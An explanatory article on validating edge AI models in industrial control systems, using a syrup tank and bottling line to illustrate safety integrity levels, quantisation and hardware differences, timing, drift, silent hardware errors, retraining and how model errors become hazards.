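# Edge AI in industrial control: the risks of poor validation, and what hardware attestation, cautious pilots and domain experts do about them

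## Edge AI inside an industrial control system

Edge AI makes predictions or decisions on or near the device where the data arises, instead of in a distant data centre. In industry, the device may be a machine's controller, a gateway that connects machines to a network, or a smart camera above a conveyor. The equipment around it is operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment in plants such as bakeries and oil refineries. Anyone who installs a model in such a plant adds it to a control system, and often a safety system, that already works without it.

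In July 2026 guidance, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security associates edge AI more with running a trained model locally on new data (inference) than with independence from the cloud. Developers usually train the model centrally and then copy it to the device, which may still rely on the cloud for updates, monitoring or fallback support.

### From sensor to valve

A steam-heated tank, for example, might have to keep syrup at 72 °C. A temperature sensor in the tank sends an electrical signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs the same control program over and over. The PLC converts the signal to a number and compares it with the setpoint, or target value, of 72. The program uses the difference to work out how far to open the steam valve, and the PLC sends that figure to the valve's actuator, the motor or air-driven piston that moves it. If the syrup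 is too cool, the valve opens further, the added steam warms the syrup, and the next reading reflects the change. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a typical operational technology (OT) system as a large collection of such control loops, with screens from which operators watch the process and change setpoints. Some loops are nested, so the output of a slow outer loop becomes the setpoint of a fast inner one.

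The PLC repeats a fixed cycle, called the scan, in which it reads the inputs, runs the program and writes the outputs. *Execution rules*, documentation from the PLC maker Rockwell Automation, divides the cycle into eight steps, because the controller also exchanges values with other controllers, saves what it must remember, handles messages and finally sleeps until the next cycle is due. *PLC Processor Scan*, a post on the engineering forum Instrumentation Tools, puts a typical scan at 1 to 200 milliseconds. Very large programs can take more than a second, and the PLC may then miss an event that starts and ends between two readings of its inputs.

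A slow scan hardly matters at the syrup tank, because syrup takes minutes to warm, but it matters a great deal on a stamping press. Any model that runs inside the scan cycle has to finish in time on every scan, not just on average. A model that usually takes 40 milliseconds but occasionally takes 300 does not fit into a 100-millisecond cycle. One solution is to run the model on a separate processor and have the control program read the latest result at the start of each scan. The program then has to check how old that result is.

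Most ordinary loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds three corrections: one for the present error, one for the error accumulated so far, and one for how fast the error is changing. Model predictive control, common in refineries and chemical plants, uses a mathematical model of the process to forecast the effects of possible sequences of moves, applies the first move of the best sequence, and repeats with fresh measurements.

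### The separate safety system

If the steam valve sticks open, the syrup will keep heating even if the PLC commands the valve to close on every scan. A plant can guard against this with a second temperature sensor, a second logic unit and a second steam valve that shuts at, say, 95 °C whatever the PLC is doing. NIST calls this a safety instrumented system. Designers often keep it independent so that a failure of the ordinary control system cannot disable it. Older safety systems had no connection to the rest of the plant's controls, while some newer products combine control and safety in one package.

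Closing that second valve is a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. In a safe state, the hazard is under control, but the equipment is not necessarily off. Shutting off the steam is enough for the syrup tank, but a reactor whose contents generate their own heat may need its cooling pump to keep running. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly when needed. A wall around the tank to catch spills also protects people, but it is not part of functional safety because it does not have to act.

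Before the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays. When PLCs arrived, many specialists objected that programs were harder to understand and verify, and that a software fault could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered it (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). The international standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998, grew out of the effort to use programmable equipment safely. The same objections apply even more strongly to neural networks, because engineers can't read through their logic line by line as they can with a PLC program.

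IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how often a function may fail dangerously. The measure depends on how often the function has to act, and each such occasion is called a demand. In low-demand mode, with less than one demand a year on average, the standard limits the probability of failure per demand. It limits dangerous failures per hour in high-demand mode, with one or more demands a year, and in continuous mode, where the function operates as part of normal running.

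| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In Lundteigen's SIL 2 example, a function with a failure probability of 0.005 may fail no more than once in 200 demands. The rate of hazardous events is the demand rate multiplied by the failure probability, so with one demand a year, a hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years. In the right-hand column, SIL 2 corresponds to one dangerous failure in roughly 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation.

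A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a single safety function, not to a whole system or device. It also sets requirements for hardware, software, procedures and tools, which get stricter at each level, because the calculated probability of failure doesn't cover every kind of failure. Showing that a learned model meets the failure-probability range for a SIL is a hard statistical problem.

The same multiplication shows why a model matters to safety even when it stays outside the safety system. If poor temperature control pushes the tank to its 95 °C trip point five times a year instead of once every two years, the safety function faces ten times as many demands and moves from low-demand to high-demand mode. Some equipment has no such separation between control and safety. Lundteigen notes that safety in many machines and railway signalling systems depends on control functions that operate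 continuously, and these functions fall within functional safety. A model that helps run a press may therefore have to meet requirements that would not apply to the same model at the syrup tank.

### Where the models sit

Engineers often describe a plant's layout with the Purdue Model, which divides it into levels, from the physical equipment at level 0 to the company's business systems at levels 4 and 5. The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use it in joint guidance to show where AI appears. The table applies their scheme to the syrup tank example.

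| Level | At the tank | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Temperature sensor, steam valve | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Operator's screen and supervisory software | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
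| 3: site-wide supervision | Database of past readings, production scheduling | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Orders, planning, accounts | Language models and AI agents, sometimes working on data exported from the plant |

So small predictive models dominate the lower levels, and language models are mostly used in the office. That division may not last, because the Canadian centre already lists small language models among the kinds of AI an edge device can run.

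Vision inspection and setpoint optimisation are two common uses of edge AI. Vision inspection puts a camera and a model beside the production line. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in a disposable gas lighter factory, where a neural network finds misaligned parts and surface cracks as the lighters pass. Setpoint optimisation goes further, because the model searches for better operating values and may apply them. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* (February 2026) gives the examples of adjusting injection pressure to reduce rejects and welding temperature to strengthen joints. Predictive maintenance is more mature. Chigullapally and colleagues also summarise a case in which a model trained on three years of readings from an industrial press, including motor speed, oil level and pressure,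 predicted breakdowns up to a month ahead.

Firms move a model to the edge when they need the answer quickly, when the data is too bulky to send, or when the plant must keep running after the connection drops. Some also want to keep their process data on site. A cloud server is enough for a forecast a month ahead. But a five-megapixel monochrome camera at 30 frames a second produces about 150 megabytes of raw data a second, and few plants would want to send that to a distant server to check lighters for cracks. A local model can still be too slow, and Chigullapally and colleagues point out that defective products may pass without inspection if it processes images more slowly than the line moves.

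These advantages come with drawbacks. Keeping the model and its data on a factory-floor device exposes them to anyone who can access the device, physically or over the network. Offline operation delays security patches and makes supervision harder. Patching is already slow in industry, according to Chigullapally and colleagues, because an update often means halting the production line, so plants postpone or skip it. The Canadian centre also points to the cost of hardware, energy and upkeep for a whole fleet of devices, and warns that autonomous systems may act faster than people can intervene. Even with local inference, some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC.

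### Four degrees of authority

A model's Purdue level does not determine how much it can affect the process. A fault detector on a level 1 controller may only write to a log, while an optimiser at level 3 may change setpoints continually. It helps to distinguish four degrees of authority.

In shadow mode, a model takes in the tank's readings and its output goes only to a file for engineers to study later, not to equipment or operators. In advisory mode, the output appears on a screen and the operator decides whether to act on it. For example, the model might recommend 71 °C for a thinner batch of syrup.

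At the third degree of authority, the model changes the setpoint itself, within limits that the PLC enforces, perhaps 70 to 74 °C. The PID loop still moves the valve. Model predictive control has adjusted setpoints for decades, but here the relation between readings and setpoint comes from training data, and engineers may be unable to explain a particular output. The fourth degree removes the conventional controller from the control path, so the model sets the valve position directly.

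Specialists in industrial AI often call the third and fourth degrees "closed loop", meaning that the model's output changes the process without a person's approval. Control engineers use the phrase more broadly, for any loop in which measurements feed back into control, so by their definition the tank already ran in closed loop without a model. When a model moves from advising to changing setpoints, a person no longer approves the changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution at this step because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

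A model's authority is also different from the harm its mistakes can cause. An inspection camera that triggers a reject gate has the highest level of authority on the scale because it drives an actuator, but its usual mistake is to scrap a good lighter. A model that can move a reactor's temperature setpoint by two degrees has less authority but may do far more harm.

There seems to be no reliable figure for 2025 or 2026 on how many firms use AI for control rather than only for analytics or advice. The closest figures come from the OECD. Among EU manufacturers with at least ten employees, 10.6% used some form of AI in 2024, and 2.8% used it to optimise production processes. The second figure includes predictive maintenance and quality control, so it is better read as a rough upper limit for control than as an estimate. It varies by industry, reaching 10.7% in petroleum and 7.6% in pharmaceuticals.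 Only 1.5% of manufacturers used AI that lets machines move by autonomous decision, a category that covers robots, vehicles and drones but not process equipment such as the syrup tank. The OECD calls for more detailed survey data on how AI is used within production.

The ceiling has probably risen since. Across all sectors, the share of EU firms using AI rose by 6.5 percentage points in a year to 20% in 2025, according to the Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, though the most common use was analysing written language. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026*, a survey of more than 140 manufacturers, gives a much higher number, with 18% reporting that they used "physical AI / closed-loop systems" and 42% machine learning. But the "physical AI" category mixes robots with process control, and 84% of the group already report measurable value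 from AI, so they are unlikely to be typical of industry.

### Verification and validation

Verification shows that a model meets its specification, for example that it predicts the syrup's temperature to within one degree on an agreed set of test data. Validation shows that the model meets the plant's needs when it runs on the device installed there. For the tank, this means that the syrup stays good and the safety valve has no extra trips as batches, seasons and sensors change.

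## Why a model that passed its tests fails on the plant floor

Engineers usually test a model on a workstation with recorded data and then copy it to a device in the plant. The copy often uses a different number format and runs on a different chip, which it shares with other software. Over time, the sensors that supply its inputs age, the process changes, and a new version replaces the model. Any of these changes can invalidate earlier test results, often without an error message.

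### Conversion to 8-bit numbers

Developers train most models with 32-bit numbers, but many edge devices calculate with 8-bit integers because these need a quarter of the memory and run faster on suitable chips. This conversion is called quantisation. For each set of values, the conversion software picks a range, divides it into 255 equal steps and rounds every value to the nearest step.

Suppose one input to a model at the syrup tank is the difference between the measured and expected temperatures, with a range of −50 to +50 °C. Encoding it in 8 bits gives steps of 100/255, or about 0.39 °C, so any difference below about 0.2 °C rounds to zero. If a leaking steam valve at first keeps the syrup 0.15 °C warmer than expected, the 32-bit model might detect it, but the 8-bit model receives only zeros. A range of −5 to +5 °C would shrink the step to 0.04 °C, but the model could no longer tell a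 deviation of 6 °C from one of 40 °C.

The software normally chooses ranges by running sample inputs, the calibration data, through the model. If it takes the smallest and largest values, one extreme sample stretches the range and makes every other value coarser. In *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026), two tools converted roughly the same part of an object detector to 8 bits. The detection score fell by 37% with the tool that used the extremes and did not measurably change with the one that used a running average. The paper attributes the difference to this stretching.

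Even a successful conversion can change individual decisions. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four common tools, then compared the converted models' decisions with the originals'. All 34 strict 32-bit conversions reproduced every decision. Some of the 8-bit results on 7,854 images follow.

| Model | Conversion tool | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Decisions changed |
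|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | −0.15 | 4.07% |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | −0.06 | 3.65% |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | −0.42 | 2.42% |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | −2.57 | 10.19% |
| EfficientNet B0 | TensorRT | −84.25 | 98.13% |

An accuracy check with a tolerance of one point would pass the first three conversions and reject the last two. The conversion in the first row corrected 102 of the original model's errors but introduced 114 new ones, so the two nearly cancelled out. An inspection camera whose model changed in the same way would have about the accuracy that the factory approved, but it would pass some cracked lighters that the tested model would have rejected.

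When a conversion preserves accuracy, most of the changed decisions are borderline cases. Rane therefore picked the 200 training images on which the original model was least certain and checked whether each converted model still made the same decisions. This test flagged all 40 image conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions and none of the exact ones. Using 200 random images instead caught 95% of those 40. The models were public and ran on a server-type processor, so the percentages won't carry over to a plant, but any plant that has the original model and its training data can run the test.

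Disagreement between the original and 8-bit versions of a model is also a sign that the answer may be wrong. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), ResNet-50 was 30.1% accurate on images where the two outputs clearly diverged and 70.8% accurate on the rest. The conversion didn't necessarily cause the errors, since hard images tend to produce both errors and disagreement, but the disagreements are a good place to start a manual review.

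### The same model on another chip

A plant may test a converted model file on one device and install it on several others. Shin ran the same 8-bit ResNet-50 file on pairs of devices with 1,000 images. When both devices used the same low-level routine for integer arithmetic, their results matched on all 1,000. When the routines differed, results matched on 958 to 965 images, with no loss of accuracy. With the 32-bit version, results matched on every image.

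*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) reports that 8-bit outputs were byte-for-byte identical on different ARM processors, even when the processors apparently used different routines. This seems to contradict Shin's findings, but both studies agree that these processors add up the integer products exactly. Shin attributes the differences to the next step, where a routine scales the sum back to 8 bits and rounds it. The routines in the ARM study came from a single software library and presumably round the same way. On some x86 processors, an instruction also caps intermediate sums at 32,767, so the result depends on which products it pairs. The software library therefore matters as much as the chip, and Shin's advice to revalidate the model on every type of device is sound.

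Larger failures can also go unnoticed. When Shin submitted an already quantised model to a Qualcomm accelerator, the accelerator ignored the model's scale settings. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, yet the model compiled and ran without an error. A DEEPX accelerator rejected the same kind of file at build time, which is much safer.

Preprocessing, the code that prepares sensor data for the model, can fail in the same way. A model trained on pixel values from 0 to 1 may receive values from 0 to 255, or a camera may send colours in blue, green, red order to a model trained on red, green, blue. In Shin's tests, changing how images were resized and cropped lowered accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times as much as quantisation did. If a model was trained on 1,000 vibration readings a second and the device supplies 500, a 50 Hz vibration will have the same pattern in the data as a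 100 Hz vibration had in training. Output can also be misread. Rane points out that one tool's 8-bit models return raw integer codes, and a program that doesn't convert them back to real units will treat the codes as the answer.

Engineers can catch these mismatches by feeding the same raw sensor recording through both the development software and the installed device, then comparing the numbers that enter and leave the model in each. Comparing only the final accuracy would not show where an error came from.

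### Late answers

A control program with a 10-millisecond cycle runs 8.64 million times a day. If one inference in 100,000 is late, the program misses about 86 deadlines a day. When the model runs inside the PLC's scan, a watchdog timer may abort the whole cycle after a missed deadline, as *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes. If the model runs on a separate processor, the control program has only an old result to use.

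Those 86 misses are easier to tolerate if they are spread over the day. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (Kang, 2026) found that late results on small NVIDIA Jetson computers came in clusters of up to 16 in a row. In a 10-millisecond cycle, 16 late results in a row would leave the controller without a fresh result for 160 milliseconds.

Kang's boards also missed deadlines because of a power setting. Software on the board used timings from the 25-watt mode to choose the slowest processor speed that should still meet a deadline of about 5 milliseconds. In the 15-watt mode, the memory runs more slowly, and the model missed 25% to 28% of its deadlines. New timings from the 15-watt mode cut the misses to below 1%.

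Other software on the device causes delays too. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran an image classifier on a Jetson's main processor while other programs used the processor, memory and disk. The average time per image rose from 14.5 to 104 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% took at least 165 milliseconds, against a limit of 100. The classifier's answers didn't change, so it would have passed an accuracy test.

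A version on the Jetson's graphics processor stayed below 11 milliseconds, even with up to four other models on the same processor. But on similar hardware, Kang found that a second model on the graphics processor delayed 10% to 14% of cycles, while the median time barely changed. So engineers can't assume that a graphics processor will isolate the model from other work.

Swami proposes passing a device only if its outputs stay stable under load and 99% of its answers arrive in time. Testing both together is a good idea, but the 99% threshold is far too loose for fast control, because it would allow 86,400 late answers a day on a 10-millisecond cycle.

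Heat can slow a device that was fast enough at first. Fanless computers suit dusty places, but a processor that gets too hot lowers its own speed, which engineers call throttling. Marasini and Zhou (2026), in *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS*, ran an object detector on a fanless Raspberry Pi 5, a low-cost single-board computer, in a room at about 23 °C. The board throttled 1,823 times in 30 minutes and averaged 12.3 frames a second, against 14.5 with a fan. Capping the processor's speed at three quarters of its maximum stopped the throttling and reduced the frame rate by less than 2%. However, in exploratory tests at 27 °C and above, temperatures common beside a steam-heated tank, controlling the speed no longer kept the fanless board cool enough.

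Short benchmarks miss delays that are rare or appear only after sustained use. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a model for images and text began to throttle only after 14 to 17 minutes, and then slowed by about 24%. A five-minute benchmark would have missed that slowdown. With a 10-millisecond cycle, it would also cover only 30,000 cycles, so if one result in 100,000 were late, the test would probably not catch any.

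A heat test with one model doesn't show whether the computer will throttle with another. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) describes earlier work on a Jetson computer in an enclosure at 40 °C. The computer throttled under an artificial stress test but not with an object detector that drew about half the power.

Sometimes the model isn't running on the intended hardware. Shin found a case in which the software listed a graphics accelerator as available but used the main processor without warning, so an inference took 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41. Quantisation doesn't always make a model faster. The 8-bit ResNet-50 ran about twice as fast as the 32-bit version on two processors with a suitable instruction, and about 1.7 times slower on two without it.

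The timing of ordinary inference software may also be too irregular for real-time control. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) rules out one standard interface for the control system of the MAST-U fusion machine because the interface's inference times were long and uneven. It describes the server built instead, which reserves its memory before inference begins.

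Moving the controller itself onto a general-purpose computer carries a similar risk. *Potential gains of communication-compute-control co-design based performance optimization methods in cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports that message timing varied by 36.6 microseconds for a hardware PLC and 286 microseconds for a software PLC on a virtual machine. Both variations are small compared with a 10-millisecond cycle, but the software PLC also stopped occasionally, and the researchers had to restart its operating system.

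A useful timing test runs the finished device for hours in its real enclosure, at the highest expected temperature and in the power mode it will use, with all its other software busy. It should log every response time, so engineers can see the slowest response and the longest run of missed deadlines as well as the average.

### Faulty sensors and unfamiliar conditions

A sensor can mislead a model without producing an impossible value. Dried syrup on the tank's temperature probe delays its response, and a stuck probe may report 71.8 °C indefinitely. A simple range check would accept the readings in both cases. Correcting a faulty sensor can also cause errors. If the probe read 0.8 °C too low while engineers collected the training data, the model will treat a normal tank as overheated after a technician recalibrates the probe.

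Published measurements of how stuck or dirty plant sensors affect edge models seem to be scarce. There is more work on cameras. In *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026) present a framework that generates fault scenarios for small autonomous robots. A language model writes descriptions of camera faults, such as fog, glare or an overheated sensor. An image generator then alters real photographs to match, and a third model filters out pictures that don't fit their descriptions. These steps run beforehand on a larger computer, and the robot only looks up the stored results.

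The researchers tested a lane-following model on 460 of these scenarios. Its typical error (root mean square) rose by up to 99%, from 0.105 to 0.209. In the worst scenario, labelled "slight" fog, only 31% of its predictions were within 0.10 of the correct position.

The 99% figure is hard to reconcile with their report that the share of variation the model explains fell from about 85% to 75.5%. If the error had doubled on comparable data, the unexplained share would have quadrupled from about 15% to 60%. It rose only to 24.5%, which corresponds to an increase in error of about 28%, so the two error figures probably come from data or calculations that aren't comparable. The test shows that clean images overstated the model's performance, but it gives little idea of how a real dirty lens would affect a factory camera.

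It is also unclear how much the language model contributes, because Pasandideh and Rettberg haven't yet compared their scenarios with random faults. They cite another system, LOFT, which used language models to choose faults for a simulated self-driving car and found over 90% more critical faults than random selection and another baseline. *FaultGene* (2026) runs generated faults in a setup closer to the finished product, a hardware-in-the-loop rig where real control hardware receives signals from a simulated vehicle. It includes faults in the computer as well as in the sensors.

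A plant can start with a much simpler test, in which engineers take a week of recorded readings and freeze, shift, delay or remove one signal at a time. They then check how far the model's output moves and whether any part of the system reports a fault. For the syrup tank, the test cases should include the recalibrated probe.

Conditions missing from the training data are harder to test, because a standard model produces an output even for unfamiliar inputs. A model trained only on sugar syrup will still recommend a temperature for glucose syrup. The usual way of splitting data can hide such gaps. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) warns that ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly divides the same records into training and test sets, distorts estimates of how well a model will handle future sensor drift. A fairer test is to train the model on records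 from January to September and test it on those from October to December. Engineers can also hold back all the records for one product or machine and test the model on those.

### Drift

Sensor drift is one form of what machine learning researchers call drift, a change after deployment that makes a model less accurate. Drift comes in two forms that need different tests. The first is a change in P(x), which describes how often different inputs x occur. In summer, for example, syrup may arrive at the tank warmer than in any of the training data. The second, called concept drift, is a change in P(y|x), the relation between the inputs and the outcome y that the model predicts. For example, as limescale builds up on the tank's steam coil, the same valve position delivers less heat.

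Software can detect the first kind by comparing recent inputs with the training data. It may miss the second completely, because the inputs can look normal even when their relationship to the outcome has changed. To detect the second kind reliably, a plant needs true outcomes, which are often scarce. A plant that takes one laboratory sample per eight-hour shift gets three true values a day, while a model on a 10-millisecond cycle makes 8.64 million predictions.

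This delay matters for soft sensors, models that estimate a quantity the plant can't measure continuously, such as concentration. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that their estimates can go wrong after maintenance or a change in raw material or control policy. Sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining may then take hours or days, while the biased estimates continue to affect control and alarms. According to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), alarms based on prediction error are inherently late because the error may grow only after the process has changed.

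*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) trained an anomaly detector on 2015 data from a water-treatment test plant and ran it on the plant's 2017 data. The detector raised about three or four false alarms an hour, many of them from a few sensors. Recalibrating it with 2017 data didn't solve the problem. The paper concludes that the relation between the signals had changed and that the model needed retraining, but acknowledges that the evidence for this is indirect.

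Drift alarms can raise false alarms. Industrial data fluctuates too much for a fixed threshold to work, according to *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025). The paper's method measures how much the data normally varies from one period to the next, then compares new changes with that variation. Before deployment, engineers can replay old data in date order to see how quickly the model gets worse and how soon the alarm goes off. Once the model is running, they still need regular samples of the true outcome.

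### Silent hardware errors

Memory and processors occasionally change a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, without reporting an error. *AFarePart* (2025) lists voltage noise, timing faults and radiation among the causes. The damage depends on which bit changes. In the earlier example, where an 8-bit value has steps of 0.39 °C, changing the lowest bit shifts the value by 0.39 °C and changing the highest shifts it by about 50 °C. Low-bit errors are more common in low-power devices, according to *AFarePart*, and their effects can add up.

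The effect of a flipped bit also depends on where it is stored. An error in an intermediate result affects one inference, but an error in one of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, affects every inference until the device reloads the model. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier work in which flipping a single high bit in the weights could make a network's output almost random. Most flips would do far less. There seem to be no good public figures on how often such errors occur in industrial edge devices, so they are hard to rank against the other causes.

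Engineers can test for these errors by flipping bits in software or by exposing the hardware to radiation. Radiation tests are more realistic, but *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) notes that time and access to facilities limit them. During operation, two processors can do the same calculation and compare the results. This works poorly with two different chips because it causes false alarms. Shin found that two healthy chips of different types can disagree on about 4% of images. Identical chips avoid those false alarms but may share a design fault.

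A simple check is to run a stored input through the model every few minutes and compare the output with the known answer. On the same device and software, 8-bit arithmetic should normally give exactly the same result, so any difference is worth investigating. One input won't test every weight, so the device should also recalculate a checksum of the weights in memory. Hardware attestation doesn't replace these checks, because it reports which files the device loaded but doesn't detect later changes to them in memory.

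### Updates and retraining

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but it produces a model that nobody has tested. Even rebuilding the same model without retraining it can change its behaviour. When Rane repeated one 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50 with different calibration images, the two versions disagreed on 3.44% of decisions, almost as often as either disagreed with the original. A test report therefore applies only to the file that was tested, and a plant that rebuilds the file needs to test it again.

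Retraining can also make a model worse in conditions it used to handle well. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) describes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns continuously from new data loses what it learned earlier. A model at the syrup tank that retrains every week through the summer may no longer handle a cold delivery in December. According to *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), which deals with quality prediction in sintering, simply retraining on noisy stored samples often fits a model to random fluctuations instead of real changes in the process.

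*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a metal 3D printing case in which the nozzle rises steadily as the part grows, but each model update uses data from only a limited stretch of the print. The update improved the model's predictions at first. Later the drift alarm went off again, although the researchers had introduced no new disturbance, because the print had moved beyond the conditions in the update data. The researchers see repeated detection and retraining as a way for the model to keep adapting, but it also means that the model in use is always slightly different from the one that passed the last validation test.

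Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. For a model, the test set should include rare faults, borderline cases and past failures, as well as typical data from every season and product. Engineers should compare the two versions decision by decision and examine each new error, because an average score can hide 114 of them. Releasing the update in stages limits the damage from errors the tests miss.

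A new driver, runtime or power setting can invalidate a model's old timing results even if its weights stay the same. The plant should treat any of these as a change to the model and repeat the timing tests. When Kang rebuilt several models with different inference software, slower memory delayed them only about half as much as before.

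## From a wrong output to a stopped line or an injury

Suppose the syrup tank feeds a bottling line. One machine fills the bottles, another caps them, a conveyor carries them past an inspection camera, and a robot arm stacks the finished cases on pallets. Separate models check the caps, monitor the syrup pump for wear and choose the tank's setpoint. Most of their mistakes would waste a bottle or a few minutes of production, but a few could injure someone. The harm depends less on the size of the mistake than on the equipment and people around the model.

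### Fault, failure, hazard and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, failures, hazards and harm. A fault is an abnormal condition in a component, such as dried syrup on the temperature probe or a corrupted weight in a model. A failure occurs when a component or system stops doing its job, such as when the controller no longer holds the syrup at 72 °C. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tank of very hot syrup, and harm is the injury or damage itself.

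A fault may never cause a failure. If the corrupted weight affects only the model's output for glucose syrup, and the plant never makes any, nothing happens. Most failures also cause no harm. When the syrup overheats, the second valve shuts off the steam at 95 °C, and the plant loses some production. The hazard, however, is always present, even when all the equipment works.

*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) traces how a model's behaviour can disturb the control system and cause a process deviation, which can lead to a hazardous condition and then a physical consequence. Syrup heats the same way whether an operator, a software bug or a model opened the valve. A safeguard that acts on the temperature can therefore protect against all three, provided the model can't alter the safeguard.

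### A false alarm that stops the line

The camera inspects 100,000 bottles a day, and 0.1% of them have a bad cap. Its model flags 99% of the bad caps (its sensitivity) and 1% of the good ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cap | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Good cap | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real. The model classifies 99% of bottles correctly, but good bottles outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces far more false alarms than real ones. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a camera that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

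If p is the share of defective parts (the base rate), s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

Perfect sensitivity would barely help, because it would add only one real alarm a day. Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. If the capping machine improved until only 0.01% of caps were bad, the share of alarms that were real would fall to about 1%.

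At these rates, stopping the line at every alarm is unworkable. A line that makes 100,000 bottles in 24 hours handles one every 0.864 seconds, and the camera would raise an alarm about every 79 seconds of running time. If each alarm stopped the line for 30 seconds, daily output would fall to about 72,400 bottles, and two-minute stops would reduce it to about 39,600. An operator who finds ten good caps for every bad one may also start clearing alarms without looking.

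A gate that pushes flagged bottles off the conveyor is a better response, because a false alarm then wastes one bottle. The plant could also send flagged bottles to a second inspection. If the second inspection had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, about 91% of the bottles that failed both would be bad. But a second camera running the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

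The line still needs to stop when the capping machine itself breaks. It could stop after three flagged bottles in a row. If false alarms are unrelated, three good bottles in a row would be wrongly flagged and stop the line about once in ten days, while a machine that spoils every cap would stop it within three bottles 97% of the time. This calculation would not hold if there were a drop of syrup on the lens, which could make the camera flag every bottle.

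Anomaly detectors that monitor a whole process need the same care. If the water-treatment detector that raised three or four false alarms an hour on newer data had been able to shut down the plant, it would have sent 72 to 96 shutdown commands a day.

### A missed warning

A false alarm gives people something to check. But when a model misses a worn pump bearing, its output looks the same as it does for a healthy pump, and operators learn of the mistake when the pump seizes.

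At the tank, that pump keeps the syrup moving past the steam coil. When it stops, the syrup near the coil keeps heating while the syrup around the temperature probe cools. The controller responds to the low reading by opening the steam valve further. The controller has no fault, but because the warning was missed, it makes the overheating worse. If the safety system's sensor sits in the same cool spot, the safety system may not respond to the overheating.

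How much a missed warning matters depends partly on which other checks the plant still carries out. Suppose that a company has 20 such pumps, that four of them would fail each year without any checks, and that technicians' monthly inspections catch 70% of those failures in time. That leaves 1.2 failures a year. Replacing the inspections with a model that catches 90% would reduce that to 0.4, and using both would reduce it to 0.12 if their misses are independent. But if drift later cuts the model's detection rate to 50%, a company that dropped its inspections will have two failures a year, more than before it bought the model.

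A model cannot detect a problem that leaves no trace in its inputs. *The Two-Cent Part That Shut Down a Factory for a Month* (Podgortsev, 2026) describes a shutdown caused by a kind of failure that nobody had thought to monitor. More training on data from the existing sensors would not make such a failure detectable. Someone who knows the equipment has to suspect the failure and add a measurement that would reveal it.

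### An unsafe setpoint or movement

A control system can follow a harmful setpoint without detecting a fault. Suppose the plant introduces a thicker syrup, and the model, which was trained without data on it, outputs a setpoint of 88 °C. If the PLC has no limit on the setpoint, it will hold the syrup at 88 °C as designed. An alarm that compares the temperature with the setpoint won't go off, because the two match.

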